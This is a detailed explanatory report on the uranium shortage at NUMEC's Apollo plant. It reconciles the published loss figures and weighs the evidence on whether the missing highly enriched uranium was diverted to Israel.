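Searches, cameras and detectors also help to explain an inventory difference. If a plant has searched everyone who left and can show that its cameras and detectors were working, a shortage of 5 kilograms is more likely to be in the pipes. If anyone could have walked out with a container, investigators cannot rule out theft, however careful the accounting was. Seals make the accounts more accurate. When a container's seal is intact, staff can rely on its earlier measurement instead of opening and sampling it again, which would add new errors.

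Accounting in turn provides a check on the guards. In its 1995 guidance, the NRC says that requiring the accounting system to defend against the same conspiracies as the physical security system would be excessive. The accounting system has the narrower task of preventing an insider from covering up a theft. For most jobs, the company must assume one dishonest employee. If someone has authority over both the accounts and security, as a safeguards manager might, the company must assume that this person is working with another employee. The NRC suggests having three people present when such a manager does accounting work, or having a third party check the work afterwards.

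Part 73, which the NRC is revising, covers physical security. NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), a proposal published in June, would replace many detailed instructions with performance standards and let companies choose how to meet them. The NRC says the revised rules would still protect against credible threats. Performance standards suit accounting fairly well, since an inspector can calculate from a plant's measurements whether it would notice a missing 5 kilograms. Inspectors would find it harder to judge whether a new arrangement of guards and cameras would stop a thief, because thefts are rare and a plant that has never had one may never have faced an attempt.

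## How much uranium was missing at Apollo?

Published figures for the shortage at Apollo range from 53 to 463 kilograms of uranium-235. They cover different periods, and some are for a single contract rather than the whole plant.

### The company

Zalman Shapiro worked at the Bettis Laboratory on the Nautilus and on fuel for the Shippingport power station. He then founded NUMEC to develop better ways of processing nuclear fuel, and he ran the Apollo plant until the early 1970s. According to Mattson, some of the firm's first capital came from Apollo Industries, whose three leading figures included Shapiro's business partner David Lowenthal.

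The plant received its first uranium, leased from the AEC, in December 1957, and its first uranium for government work in August 1959. It converted uranium hexafluoride into oxides and carbides and made these into fuel for naval, research and power reactors and for the experimental rocket engine. It also recovered uranium from its own scrap and from other firms' scrap. Many of the scrap contracts involved less than a kilogram of uranium.

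NUMEC often took on work that no one had done before. Such jobs at first yielded little product and a lot of scrap, which the plant had to dissolve, purify and reuse. Uranium enriched above 5 percent had its own production and scrap lines, but within those lines material from many customers passed through the same equipment. By 1967, when Lovett described the plant's controls, NUMEC had a materials control manager with a staff of twelve who kept idle uranium in vaults and weighed or checked uranium whenever it moved. Two years earlier, AEC surveyors had blamed much of the trouble at Apollo on the company's failure to assign enough qualified full-time professionals.

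Atlantic Richfield, an oil company, bought NUMEC in 1967, and Babcock & Wilcox, which built nuclear reactors, took over in 1971. In autumn 1977 an evaluation of the plant recommended stronger safeguards. *A Safeguards Case Study of the Nuclear Materials and Equipment Corporation* (Altman, Hockert and Quinn, 1980) reports that Babcock & Wilcox stopped producing HEU there before it could carry out the recommendations.

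### How the AEC found the shortage

NUMEC shipped the last of its product to Westinghouse on 12 August 1964. In September the AEC's Oak Ridge office counted the uranium at Apollo and found about 186 kilograms on the Westinghouse job, but the books showed 274. In October the office told NUMEC that the differences were larger than it would normally accept. But the plant had been running during the count, so some of the missing 88 kilograms might have been in the process equipment. NUMEC asked Oak Ridge to delay the audit of its records, then asked for another delay so that a new accountability officer could learn the job. In December the two sides cancelled the survey because too much time had passed to finish it properly.

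Oak Ridge returned in April 1965, when the contract was due to close. NUMEC had declared losses of about 33 kilograms of uranium-235 on the job. Oak Ridge's inventory showed a loss of about 53 kilograms, for which NUMEC would owe about $735,000. In July NUMEC refused to accept the result because the inventory left out the used air filters. Measuring the uranium in them would be difficult and expensive, so the company proposed to record them as holding the difference between what it had received and what it had shipped. The records would then have accounted for all the missing uranium, regardless of how much the filters actually held. Oak Ridge rejected the proposal.

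On 10 August 1965 Shapiro and his colleagues met three AEC commissioners, Glenn Seaborg, James Ramey and Gerald Tape. Shapiro said that work on Navy fuel had produced some of the waste, and that NUMEC had paid the AEC up to $1 million for material lost in earlier years. The company had therefore been losing considerable amounts of uranium before the Westinghouse job closed.

That autumn, with AEC staff watching, NUMEC dug up waste it had buried in 1962 and 1963. It had thought the waste held very little uranium, but in 1964 it concluded that its estimates had been too low. NUMEC eventually recovered about 7.4 kilograms of uranium-235 from the pits and returned it for credit on the Westinghouse account. Soil under the 1963 pit held about 2 kilograms more, spread too thinly to recover.

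### The survey of November 1965

In November the AEC sent a team from headquarters, with help from its Oak Ridge and New York offices. The team had to establish how much uranium-235 the plant had lost since 1957 and why it had lost so much on the Westinghouse job. The team applied the standards the AEC used for its own plants. Samuel McDowell, an official in the AEC's materials management division, issued the report, DNMM-53, in April 1966.

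The team used gamma-ray detectors to scan 731 air filters and 177 containers of combustible waste. Even so, its estimate of the Westinghouse loss rose from 53 kilograms to 61, about 6 percent of the uranium-235 that NUMEC had received for the job.

For the whole plant, the team found that NUMEC had received 14,693 kilograms of uranium-235 since 1957 and could not produce or account for shipping 178 of them, or 1.21 percent. The Atomic Energy Commission attributed 84.2 kilograms of this to known losses:

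- 58 kilograms in liquid waste;
- 14 in gases from the stacks;
- 5 on shoe covers, in laundry and in dirt that workers tracked out of the plant;
- 3 in accidents;
- 2.2 in the soil of the burial pit;
- 2 in drums of liquid waste.

That left 93.8 kilograms with no known cause, or 0.64 percent of receipts.

The amounts on the list are less exact than their decimals suggest. Most came from plant records, but the team filled gaps with calculation and judgment. Liquid waste is by far the largest entry, so an error there could change the total considerably. But to account for all of the 93.8 kilograms, the plant would have had to discharge about 152 kilograms in liquid waste, 2.6 times the team's estimate.

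The surveyors could not reconstruct where or when the losses had happened. They asked for production records on the Westinghouse job and others, and learned that supervisors had accidentally destroyed many of them while cleaning up during a strike in January and February 1964. They could not match the surviving batch records to dates or to a sequence of steps. The report concluded that the plant's total loss was larger than at comparable firms, but not by an unexpected amount.

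### NUMEC's explanation

S. A. Weber, NUMEC's accountability representative, gave the company's account of the loss in a letter of 29 December 1965, which the General Accounting Office later reprinted. He wrote before the AEC had finished its calculations, put the Westinghouse shortage at about 55 kilograms, and gave two causes for the loss.

One was the process itself. The rocket fuel consisted of fine, carbon-coated uranium carbide particles, which no one had made on a production scale before. Workers mixed uranium oxide with graphite, pressed and baked the mixture, crushed it and melted it in an electric arc. They ground up the ingots, rounded the grains in a plasma torch and coated them in a furnace filled with methane and an inert gas. Weber called the operation extremely dirty and dusty, and thought it might have lost as much as 30 kilograms, or 3 percent of the material.

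The other was scrap. By his count, the job had sent 542 kilograms of scrap uranium through the recovery line, of which 153 kilograms was recycled during production, 324 was left over at the end, and 65 was in oxide that Westinghouse had rejected. NUMEC kept each customer's scrap separate only until dissolving it. It then ran one job after another without cleaning out the equipment, and divided the recovered uranium among the customers in proportion to what each had put in.

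It also assumed that each recovery job lost 1.5 percent. During 1965 NUMEC ran two large scrap jobs separately and found that it lost 4.1 percent on one and about 3 percent on the other. Weber took 3.5 percent as a better figure and applied it to the recovery contracts NUMEC had closed between 1960 and 1963, which covered 1,020 kilograms of uranium-235. At that rate the losses came to 36 kilograms, but NUMEC had declared only 15. If the customers on those contracts had received their uranium in full, the other 21 kilograms must have come from somewhere else, and Weber thought that much of it had in effect come from Westinghouse.

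The two causes together explain at most 51 of Weber's 55 kilograms. They leave at least 10 of the AEC's 61 kilograms unexplained, and at least 16 of the 67 by which the contract was finally short. The 30 kilograms for dust was a rough estimate. NUMEC had never repeated the process, and Weber could compare it only with jobs that had the same number of steps but used less dusty material. He said NUMEC had lost similar amounts on those jobs. The scrap argument is stronger because NUMEC had measured the higher loss rate, although on only two jobs.

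Weber's letter plausibly explains why losses from several jobs ended up on one account, but it does much less to explain the shortage for the plant as a whole. If Westinghouse uranium went to another customer, the loss moved from that customer's account to Westinghouse's, and the plant's total did not change. The uranium that NUMEC lost in scrap recovery most probably went into the liquid waste, for which the AEC's team had already allowed 58 kilograms. NUMEC later disputed the AEC's calculations and maintained that other processing losses could account for the 93.8 kilograms. That would be true if the team's estimates were far too low, or if a lot of uranium was stuck in the plant.

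### The auditors' answers

In September 1966, Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy asked the General Accounting Office to review the case, and the auditors reported the following June. They could not trace the Westinghouse uranium through the plant because the records were incomplete, but they could calculate part of the effect of mixing it with less enriched uranium. The material NUMEC received was 93.15 percent uranium-235, while 231 kilograms of uranium that it had recovered from scrap and returned by late December 1965 averaged 89.55 percent. That difference amounts to more than 8 kilograms of uranium-235.

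Auditors at the General Accounting Office thought the evidence suggested that the losses had built up over several years, as Seaborg believed, and not just during the Westinghouse job, but the state of the records prevented a firm conclusion. They found no evidence of diversion and had no reason to question the AEC's view on this. They declined to give an opinion on what had happened to the 93.8 kilograms.

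NUMEC objected to several passages in a draft of the report. It argued that "material unaccounted for" was only a convenient way of expressing the uncertainty in an inventory and should not be called a loss. The auditors disagreed, though they reworded a sentence about percentages that the company thought misleading. NUMEC also said the AEC's repeated advice to find out where losses occurred called for greater effort towards "a continuously moving target", since the plant kept changing its processes. The auditors replied that the company should have foreseen this and changed its accounting to match. They thought it had at best reacted when the AEC prompted it.

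The auditors also updated the total loss. By the end of 1966 NUMEC had received about 21,750 kilograms of uranium-235 and reported losing about 260, again 1.2 percent. The company objected that the rise from 178 might make its earlier reports look wrong, and said nearly all of the increase came from processing large amounts of material in the meantime. The figures are consistent with that explanation. In the 14 months after the AEC's survey, the plant received about 7,060 kilograms and its cumulative loss rose by about 82, or 1.2 percent. If thieves had caused most of the earlier loss and then stopped when the AEC began to watch closely, the loss rate should have fallen.

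But the 260 kilograms is based on NUMEC's own reports. The AEC refused to accept the company's inventory for September 1966 because NUMEC had left some known losses out of its records, labeled quantities inaccurately, and omitted about 590 filters and other items. The AEC then planned to check the inventory in spring 1967, but postponed the check when it heard that about half the uranium on hand was in scrap.

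### What NUMEC paid for

The November 1965 bill covered only the Westinghouse contract. NUMEC paid the first $500,000 that December. It eventually paid about $834,000 for the uranium itself, including about $74,000 that Westinghouse had withheld from the contract price. Rent and interest on the overdue material added about $95,000. The auditors calculated that the AEC could have collected at most $9,400 more by charging interest from the original settlement date.

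The AEC had estimated that the scrap still at Apollo in October 1965 held 32 kilograms of uranium-235, but the final shortage of 67 kilograms implies that NUMEC returned only about 27. This is why the shortage on the contract rose from 61 kilograms in early 1966 to 67 at the end of that year.

The AEC valued all 178 kilograms at about $2.1 million, using the price for 93 percent enrichment. NUMEC had settled some of the other losses when earlier contracts closed, and if Shapiro's "up to $1 million" was right, the company paid no more than about $1.8 million in total for lost uranium. The auditors also noted that if NUMEC had used Westinghouse uranium to fill other customers' orders, it could have benefited by delaying payment for the losses on those orders. They could not calculate the amount delayed from NUMEC's records.

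### Reconciling the published numbers

All the figures below are in kilograms of uranium-235.

| Period | Figure | Source | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| To April 1965 | 53 | General Accounting Office, from Oak Ridge's inventory | Westinghouse contract, without the filters |
| To October 1965 | 61 | Atomic Energy Commission | Westinghouse contract, after the headquarters survey |
| To November 1966 | 67 | General Accounting Office | Westinghouse contract, after NUMEC had returned its scrap |
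| 1957 to October 1965 | 178 | Atomic Energy Commission | Whole plant, all losses |
| 1957 to October 1965 | 93.8 | Atomic Energy Commission | The part of the 178 with no known cause |
| 1957 to December 1966 | 260 | General Accounting Office, from NUMEC's records | Whole plant, all losses |
| To 1968 | 269 | Mattson | Whole plant |
| 1957 to 1978 | 463 | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Whole plant, before decommissioning |
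| 1957 to 1978 | 337 | Mattson, from the NRC's statement to the FBI | The 463, less uranium in the buildings and equipment |
| To 1978 | 345 | Department of Energy | Whole plant |

The Westinghouse figures overlap with the plant totals, so adding them together would count some uranium twice. The 61 kilograms is not simply part of the 93.8, because it includes uranium that went into drains and stacks. The AEC could not say how much of the 84.2 kilograms of known losses belonged to Westinghouse.

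Three numbers in the records are easy to confuse because they are coincidentally similar. NUMEC owed about 93 kilograms on the Westinghouse contract before the AEC allowed for the scrap still at Apollo, the bill was for about 94 kilograms, and the unexplained loss for the whole plant was 93.8 kilograms. Thomas (2017), in *Nuclear material doled out 'like it was candy' 50 years ago*, wrote that 200 pounds of bomb-grade uranium intended for a rocket to Mars was missing. That is about 91 kilograms, close to the unexplained loss for the whole plant, but the rocket contract was finally short by 67 kilograms, or about 148 pounds.

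Mattson describes the 178 kilograms as HEU, but according to the AEC letter he summarises, the material ranged from slightly enriched to fully enriched. His introduction also rounds the total up to about 200 kilograms and the unexplained part to about 100.

The largest figures date from after the plant stopped processing HEU in 1978 and Babcock & Wilcox began to take it apart. In the early 1980s the Nuclear Regulatory Commission put the cumulative inventory difference at 463 kilograms. By then decommissioning had accounted for 95 kilograms, of which 71 had gone back to the Department of Energy. Another 31 kilograms were in the walls and floors, leaving 337. The Department of Energy's figure is 345, about 2 percent higher. If that figure was calculated in the same way as the 269 kilograms to 1968, then about 76 kilograms went missing in the last ten years of HEU work, and most of the shortage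 dates from the years when NUMEC ran the plant.

It is less clear whether the 337 kilograms include the drain and stack losses that the AEC had identified by 1965. As the term is used today, an inventory difference excludes known losses. But the 178 and 260 kilogram figures include them, and Mattson treats the 269 kilogram figure as growth from the 178. If the NRC started from the same totals, at least 84 of the 337 kilograms have a known cause.

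### How large a shortage was it?

The unexplained loss of 93.8 kilograms amounts to 3.75 significant quantities, enough for about three bombs by the IAEA's measure. This is an upper limit for the period to October 1965, because some of the lost uranium was low-enriched and could not have been used in a bomb without further enrichment.

The shortage also looks large under the NRC's current accounting rules, which limit the standard error at a Category I plant to 0.1 percent of active inventory. If the eight years to October 1965 are treated as one period, Apollo's active inventory was about twice its receipts, or 29,300 kilograms, because the plant started with no uranium. The largest permitted standard error would then be about 29 kilograms, and the company would have to investigate a difference of more than three times that, or 88 kilograms. The unexplained loss was slightly above this threshold.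 A modern plant would have taken at least 16 inventories in those years, each with a much lower threshold. The comparison is rough, since some of the uranium was low-enriched and NUMEC's scrap was harder to measure than the rules now allow.

The decommissioning showed that a lot of uranium had stuck in the plant. The 95 kilograms that Babcock & Wilcox accounted for and the 31 in the walls and floors add up to 126, more than the whole unexplained loss of 1965. But the plant processed HEU for another 13 years after the AEC's survey, so no one could tell how much of the 126 kilograms had been there then.

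## Was the missing uranium diverted to Israel?

The evidence that the US government has made public neither proves nor rules out that uranium from Apollo went to Israel. The plant's accounts cannot show where the missing uranium went, and the CIA has kept secret the one measurement that might. The rest of the evidence concerns how easily someone could have taken the uranium, NUMEC's dealings with Israeli officials, and what people at the plant remembered years later.

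Israel has never acknowledged having nuclear weapons, but the CIA concluded by the mid-1970s that it could make them. Its reactor at Dimona, in the Negev desert, runs on natural uranium and produces plutonium. *Did Israel steal bomb-grade uranium from the United States?* (Gilinsky and Mattson, 2014) argues that it did, and that Israel had a strong motive to get HEU in the years before Dimona produced enough plutonium. Israel would have had the same motive whether or not it got any HEU from Apollo. Victor Gilinsky, a former NRC commissioner, and Roger Mattson, a former NRC staff member, have argued publicly for years that Israel took the uranium.

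### The shortage in the accounts

The AEC could not explain 93.8 kilograms of the uranium-235 that NUMEC had lost by October 1965. Uranium stuck in plant equipment and stolen uranium leave the same shortfall in the accounts, so the accounts are evidence of theft only if the shortfall is unusually large. Gilinsky and Mattson note that NUMEC lost a larger share of its HEU than other firms did, and the AEC's own comparison supports this. But NUMEC also took on dirtier work than most firms, and its loss rate did not fall after the AEC began to watch the plant closely.

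Their article puts the unexplained loss at more than 330 kilograms by 1968, enough for over a dozen bombs as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. That figure appears to be the total up to 1978, and it may include losses with a known cause.

### Uranium traces near Dimona

In 1968 the CIA collected environmental samples in Israel and found HEU in them, according to Gilinsky and Mattson. Environmental sampling means gathering soil, dust or vegetation near a site and measuring the uranium in it. Any facility that handles uranium releases tiny particles, and a particle with a much higher share of uranium-235 than natural uranium must contain uranium from an enrichment plant. Dimona's reactor does not need enriched fuel, so ordinary reactor work would be a poor explanation for HEU nearby.

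The public knows of the find only at second or third hand. On 29 July 1977, Theodore Shackley, a senior CIA operations official, briefed three officials of the Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA), which had inherited the AEC's nuclear plants. Shackley was not a scientist and had not taken part in the original work. One of the three officials was Alfred Starbird, a retired general. In January 1979 the *Washington Star* reported that Starbird had told investigators about a sample of HEU from Israel with the chemical "signature" of the enrichment plant at Portsmouth, Ohio. Glenn Seaborg wrote in a note of 21 June 1978, which Mattson reproduces, that two Department of Energy inspectors had told him of enriched uranium picked up in Israel that could be identified as Portsmouth's.

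A Portsmouth signature alone would prove little, because the United States had lawfully sent HEU to Israel for a research reactor at Nahal Soreq, about 100 kilometres from Dimona. Seaborg's note mentions such sales as a possible source of the sample, though it is unclear whether he or the inspectors suggested it. Edward Giller, another of the three officials Shackley briefed, also recalled the lawful shipments and said that information from human sources could be wrong even after careful analysis.

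The enrichment level could rule out the lawful fuel for Nahal Soreq as the source, because that fuel was 93 percent uranium-235. Portsmouth also enriched uranium to 97.7 percent, and a Department of Energy history declassified in 2006 lists how much of this it made each year. According to Mattson, no other plant made uranium at that level, all of it went into fuel for American naval reactors, and NUMEC processed some of it.

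Mixing can only dilute HEU. If a sample contains equal amounts of natural uranium and 97.7 percent enriched naval uranium, a laboratory that measures it as a whole gets about 49 percent. With the 93 percent enriched Nahal Soreq fuel instead, it gets about 47 percent. A reading of 40 percent could therefore come from either source, but a reading above 93 percent could come from the Nahal Soreq fuel only if Israel had enriched it further.

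The case for a theft of naval uranium depends heavily on the CIA's sample having been 97.7 percent enriched, but no one has published the measurement. Mattson gives that figure without qualification in some passages but writes "if" in another. Of the documents he collected, only Seaborg's note directly records a find of Portsmouth uranium, and the passage Mattson quotes from it gives no enrichment level. Gilinsky and Mattson write that the CIA believed the level in its sample was unique to Portsmouth, and 97.7 percent would fit that description.

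A confirmed reading of 97.7 percent enrichment would be strong evidence that American naval uranium had reached Israel, but it would not show how much had arrived or who had sent it. NUMEC was not the only company that made naval fuel. NUMEC also lawfully exported nuclear equipment to Israel, and dust on that equipment could have carried particles there, although this would not by itself explain how they got to Dimona. The shortage that started the affair was in uranium for the Westinghouse rocket contract, which was only 93.15 percent enriched, so naval uranium at Dimona would have come from other jobs.

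The journalist Seymour Hersh gave a contrary account in his 1991 book *The Samson Option*, relying on Carl Duckett, the CIA's former deputy director for science and technology. As Mattson quotes it, the book says that CIA operatives found traces near Dimona similar to the uranium delivered to Apollo, but that Duckett and other investigators acknowledged "no meaningful correlation" between the traces and the uranium that NUMEC processed. Mattson says his own book debunks this. Hersh could not have compared the traces with Portsmouth's production of 97.7 percent uranium, because the government did not declassify those figures until 15 years later. Duckett, however, knew the CIA's evidence at first hand, and he had given the NRC a quite different account in 1978.

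According to Mattson, the CIA has released none of the operational records behind its summaries and has not named the laboratory that analysed the samples. Gilinsky and Mattson call the deletions in the released papers a "backhanded admission" that the evidence is persuasive. The deletions are weak support for that, because an intelligence agency would want to protect an informant or a way of collecting samples whether or not the evidence was persuasive.

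### What the CIA inferred

The CIA seems to have started with uranium in Israel and worked back to Apollo. In February 1978 Shackley briefed the NRC, and the outline of his talk includes a "process of deductive reasoning" about how the uranium had been obtained. It lists NUMEC, Shapiro and "Centrifuge" under the results. The last heading may mean that analysts had asked whether Israel was enriching uranium itself, but the CIA deleted the text that would explain it.

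A CIA memorandum of March 1972, probably by John Hadden, a former station chief in Tel Aviv, listed eleven facts that pointed to NUMEC. The writer concluded that, for national security purposes, the government had to assume that a diversion was "a distinct possibility". Officials guarding against a new Israeli weapon can reasonably act on a possibility, but historians and prosecutors need stronger evidence.

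Duckett went further when he briefed the NRC in February 1976. In a 1978 interview for the NRC's *Inquiry into the Testimony of the Executive Director for Operations* (1978), he recalled saying he felt there was "very clear circumstantial evidence" that the NUMEC material had gone to Israel. He called this his own judgment but accepted that his audience could have taken it for the CIA's. Gilinsky and Mattson, however, report it as the CIA's conclusion. In December 1978 GAO reported that professionals within the CIA disagreed.

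Some of Duckett's reasons were weaker than others. He cited bombing practice by Israeli A-4 aircraft that made sense to him only as preparation for dropping a nuclear bomb, but pilots would have needed the same practice to drop a bomb made with plutonium from Dimona. He also found it suspicious that NUMEC had hired the AEC's chief investigator during the inquiry into the losses, though he conceded that the man was said to be very good at accounting for nuclear materials, a skill NUMEC badly needed.

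Duckett accepted that a large gap between the books and the material on hand proved nothing by itself. But he did not believe that all the missing uranium could be stuck in pipes, because then "the plants would be going critical", meaning that a chain reaction would start. This argument is weak because a chain reaction depends on the concentration of the uranium as well as the amount, and a thin film spread through a large factory can safely hold many kilograms. Many kilograms were found spread through the Apollo building when it was decommissioned, although some of that had built up after 1965.

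Shackley was more cautious. In August 1977 he told staff of a House subcommittee that the CIA had no facts that would stand up in court. He later told Congressman Morris Udall that the agency had never obtained hard intelligence that clearly linked NUMEC to uranium bombs in Israel, although the CIA deleted half a line from the middle of that answer. He said the CIA had wanted to improve an intelligence estimate, while the FBI had wanted evidence for a criminal case.

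Several members of Congress wondered whether the US government had let Israel have the uranium. Duckett told the NRC that he would have known of any such plan and had never heard even a rumour of one. Shackley told Udall that the CIA's available files contained no sign that President Johnson had done anything to cause a diversion. No released document supports the idea.

### How easily could uranium have left the plant?

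In January 1980 the NRC published NUREG-0627, a case study of Apollo that Udall had requested. NRC staff concluded that removing the uranium from the plant would have been relatively easy. Altman and colleagues reconstructed the plant's security in the spring of 1964 from documents written between 1961 and 1973. They assumed that NUMEC had followed the procedures it had promised the AEC unless an inspection report showed otherwise. They called their statements about which safeguards were missing "somewhat conjectural".

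Part 70 did not cover physical security, so the AEC's contracts and internal manual set the rules for protecting government uranium at Apollo. The manual sorted material by how easily someone could turn it into a bomb. For uranium enriched above 80 percent, the strictest protection applied to more than 5 kilograms of uranium-235 as pure metal, but for compounds such as oxides it applied only above 75 kilograms, or three significant quantities. Below that amount, a company could keep oxide in key-locked containers in an area that guards patrolled every hour.

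Even the strictest rules were meant to stop "unauthorized persons" from removing uranium unnoticed, so a manager authorised to handle and ship it could have got past them. In October 1964 the AEC dropped these requirements for unclassified uranium when a company was financially responsible for losses, but a special inspection in 1966 found that Apollo still met them. If the NRC's staff were right, a plant could follow the rules and still be easy to steal from.

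Solid uranium oxide is so dense that enough for one bomb would take up less than three litres. According to Duckett, George Murphy, who worked for the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, visited Apollo and reported that he could have walked off with pockets full of pellets. A thief who took half a kilogram of oxide at a time would have needed about 60 trips to steal enough for one bomb.

Charles Keller, who led the oversight of Apollo's uranium accounts from the AEC's Oak Ridge office, told the FBI in 1979 that removing 50 kilograms would have taken a great deal of collusion. Forging papers for a shipment to another company would have required an accomplice there as well. His objection is strongest against a large theft in a short time, and weaker against small thefts over several years or a shipment to a buyer who was in on the plan.

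NUMEC shipped sizeable amounts of nuclear goods to Israel, and Gilinsky and Mattson write that the AEC did not check those shipments. In November 1968 a confidential source gave the FBI a four-page document about how NUMEC packed its food irradiators, machines that use radiation to preserve food. The source said it would have been a "simple matter" to hide large quantities of HEU in them and send them to Israel, but did not claim to have seen anyone do so.

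### Visits and meetings

On 10 September 1968 four Israeli officials visited NUMEC. The company's request to the AEC listed Avraham Hermoni as scientific counsellor at the Israeli embassy, Ephraim Biegun and Avraham Bendor as members of a "Department of Electronics", and Rafael Eitan as an official of the Ministry of Defence. All four had links to Israeli intelligence. Eitan had led the capture of the Nazi war criminal Adolf Eichmann, and he later ran LAKAM, a bureau that collected foreign technology for Israel's nuclear programme. In 1968, according to Mattson, he directed a covert operations unit and was on special assignment to LAKAM. Hermoni was LAKAM's station chief in Washington. Bendor was Eitan's deputy in the covert unit, and Biegun ran the technical department of Israel's security service.

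NUMEC told the AEC that the visitors had met Shapiro and four members of its energy conversion department to discuss thermoelectric generators, which turn heat from plutonium into electricity. It said it was using only unclassified information and that the Israelis were approaching other American nuclear organisations too. The FBI has released nothing about such approaches. But the business purpose was at least partly real, since Shapiro did write to Seaborg about the conditions for exporting plutonium generators, and Seaborg replied that November.

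The visit cannot explain the shortage that the AEC found in 1965, more than three years earlier. At most it shows that Israeli intelligence officers were interested in the company. Someone might have taken uranium in 1968, since NUMEC's losses kept growing, but nothing released so far connects the visit with a loss. Mattson adds that later in 1968 Eitan organised the secret diversion of 200 tons of natural uranium from Europe to Israel. That is good evidence that Israel's agents were able and willing to run such an operation, but not that they ran one at Apollo.

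FBI wiretaps and interviews in 1968 and 1969 revealed further contacts. On 3 November 1968 Shapiro hosted a meeting at his home between Hermoni and a group of American scientists. He told the AEC they had discussed how to help Israel solve technical problems. He also said he had met Jeruham Kafkafi, one of Hermoni's subordinates, about six times. The interviewers thought he was calm except when they pressed him about a June 1969 meeting with Kafkafi at Pittsburgh airport.

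Shapiro had an open commercial reason to know Israeli officials. NUMEC and the Israeli Atomic Energy Commission had set up a joint company, ISORAD, and he had dealt with the embassy's science attaché about it. He could also have met a scientific counsellor without knowing that the man was a spy. Gilinsky and Mattson reply that he later acknowledged knowing Binyamin Blumberg, LAKAM's first director. The FBI's files also contain long discussions of Shapiro's support for Israel and his standing in Jewish organisations, but neither his politics nor his religion is evidence that he stole uranium.

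### What the witnesses said

One person claimed to have seen HEU leave for Israel. On 21 March 1980 the FBI interviewed a former employee, whose name it has not released. He said that during an evening shift in late March or early April 1965, he stepped out onto the loading dock and saw Shapiro pacing while a foreman and a truck driver loaded "stove pipes" into steel cabinets on a flatbed truck. Each pipe held three or four canisters of the kind the plant normally used for HEU. He said he read on a clipboard holding the shipping order that the load was going to Israel by ship. Someone then snatched the clipboard away and an armed guard ordered him off the dock. The next day, he said, the personnel manager threatened to fire him if he talked.

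His story fits the warning the FBI received in 1968 about uranium hidden in equipment for export. He said he had kept quiet for 15 years because he had a large family to support. No other released statement confirms his story, and after 15 years he may have misremembered the details of the shipping order. He had worked at Apollo only since February 1965. He was also in dispute with Babcock & Wilcox, which had dismissed him in 1978 for abandoning his job after an illness that he blamed on the work.

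He recognised the canisters but did not report looking inside them, and a shipment to Israel was not unusual for NUMEC. Oak Ridge's count in September 1964 had already pointed to a shortage, six months before the spring 1965 loading he described, so shipments like this one could account for the whole shortage only if there had been earlier ones. According to Mattson, no one knows why the FBI stopped pursuing the witness's account.

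Other employees told the FBI about their suspicions but offered little else. In January 1969 its Pittsburgh office reported that the relatively few people it had interviewed "produced no concrete information of value" on whether Shapiro had diverted uranium. In May 1977, two FBI agents told Shackley they had still found no hard evidence.

Keller told the FBI that his "gut feeling" was that NUMEC had lost most of the uranium through mishandling and sloppy operations. His opinion deserves weight because he had overseen the plant's accounts and taken part in the late 1965 inventory. But he was not impartial, since a theft would have reflected badly on Oak Ridge, which had been responsible for surveying NUMEC. He also said that there was "absolutely no way to say how or where it went", and that if he wanted to steal nuclear material he would choose this kind of operation.

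### Process losses, holdup and the burial ground

Keller's explanation holds only if the AEC underestimated how much uranium went down the drains, up the stacks, into the equipment or into the ground. An error in the liquid waste estimate alone would have to be very large to account for all the missing uranium, but several smaller errors together could also account for it. Investigators can no longer measure what left in liquid waste or exhaust air in the 1960s, but they can still dig up what NUMEC buried.

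NUMEC and its successors buried radioactive waste between 1960 and 1970 at a 44-acre site in Parks Township, near Apollo. Thomas interviewed Robert Alvarez, a former Department of Energy adviser who had seen CIA assessments and did not accept the diversion theory. Alvarez said the only way to learn what had happened to the HEU was to complete the plant's material balance, which would require digging up the dump first.

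*Cleanup of Parks Township nuclear waste dump to begin next summer* (Troy, 2024) reports that the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers stopped a first attempt to excavate the dump in 2011 over safety problems. The Corps began digging again on 7 April 2026, starting at Trench 8. The site has ten trenches with hundreds of drums, according to CBS News' *Giant nuclear waste dump in Pennsylvania set to be dug up*. Crews remove the soil in six-inch layers, test it for radioactivity and pack it for shipment to permanent storage in Utah. The Corps expects this to take six to eight years, so the excavation has not yet tested the burial explanation.

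The cleanup may not test this well even when it is finished. The project is meant to remove dangerous waste, and a crew can tell that soil is radioactive without measuring how many grams of uranium-235 it contains. Napsha (2025), in *Army Corps says Parks Township nuclear waste remediation should be safe*, put the volume of waste at 33,000 cubic yards, or about 25,000 cubic metres. If all 93.8 kilograms were spread evenly through it, each cubic metre would contain less than 4 grams. In practice some drums would hold much more than others, and staff would have to measure each one, with errors that could add up to many kilograms.

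Even 100 kilograms of uranium-235 in the trenches would not show that the material was there in 1965, because burials continued for about five years after the AEC's survey. Markings on the drums or disposal records would have to tie it to earlier work. If the trenches held very little, the burial explanation would fail, but losses through drains and stacks could still have been underestimated. The pits that NUMEC opened in 1965 yielded only about 7 kilograms, which Duckett counted against the company's explanation.

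### What officials and researchers concluded

Seaborg generally defended Shapiro in three books and argued that the missing HEU had other possible explanations. He had been chairman of the AEC when the uranium disappeared, so a theft would have been a failure of his own agency. In his 1978 note, he wrote that the Department of Energy inspectors had told him nobody with a scientific background believed in the diversion. But Duckett, who had run the CIA's science and technology directorate for about ten years, believed there had been one.

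Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, summed up the views of ERDA, the FBI and the CIA in a memorandum of 2 August 1977. He wrote that a diversion might have occurred but that there was no evidence to prove it. He thought that each piece of evidence for one conclusion was offset by another against it, and that the president would have to make "a personal judgment—based on instinct". Gilinsky and Mattson call this contradictory, but it is consistent if Brzezinski meant that there was evidence but no proof. Their criticism of his facts is stronger. He told Carter that the FBI had just finished an investigation that in fact went on for two more years, and he understated how much uranium was missing. He also wanted to keep public attention away from the CIA's information.

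John Marcum of the National Security Council staff, who had heard from Shackley by secure telephone a few days earlier, wrote that the CIA's case was "persuasive, though not conclusive". His assessment is a clue to what the deleted passages may contain. Several people who heard some of the secret evidence thought it serious, but others who heard it were not convinced, and none of the released papers records anyone calling it proof. That makes it less likely that the government is hiding something decisive, although Shackley acknowledged that the CIA had not told the FBI everything it knew.

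Part of the disagreement came from different uses of the word "evidence". In August 1977 the NRC and ERDA announced that there was no evidence of theft or diversion. Clifford Smith, who headed the NRC's safeguards office, said he meant hard technical evidence, not speculation. Duckett said he would have told the public that there was "no direct evidence" but that some information caused concern. The phrase "no evidence" leaves out findings such as an inventory difference, a suspicious meeting or a trace of uranium, which can all make it more likely that a theft occurred without proving it.

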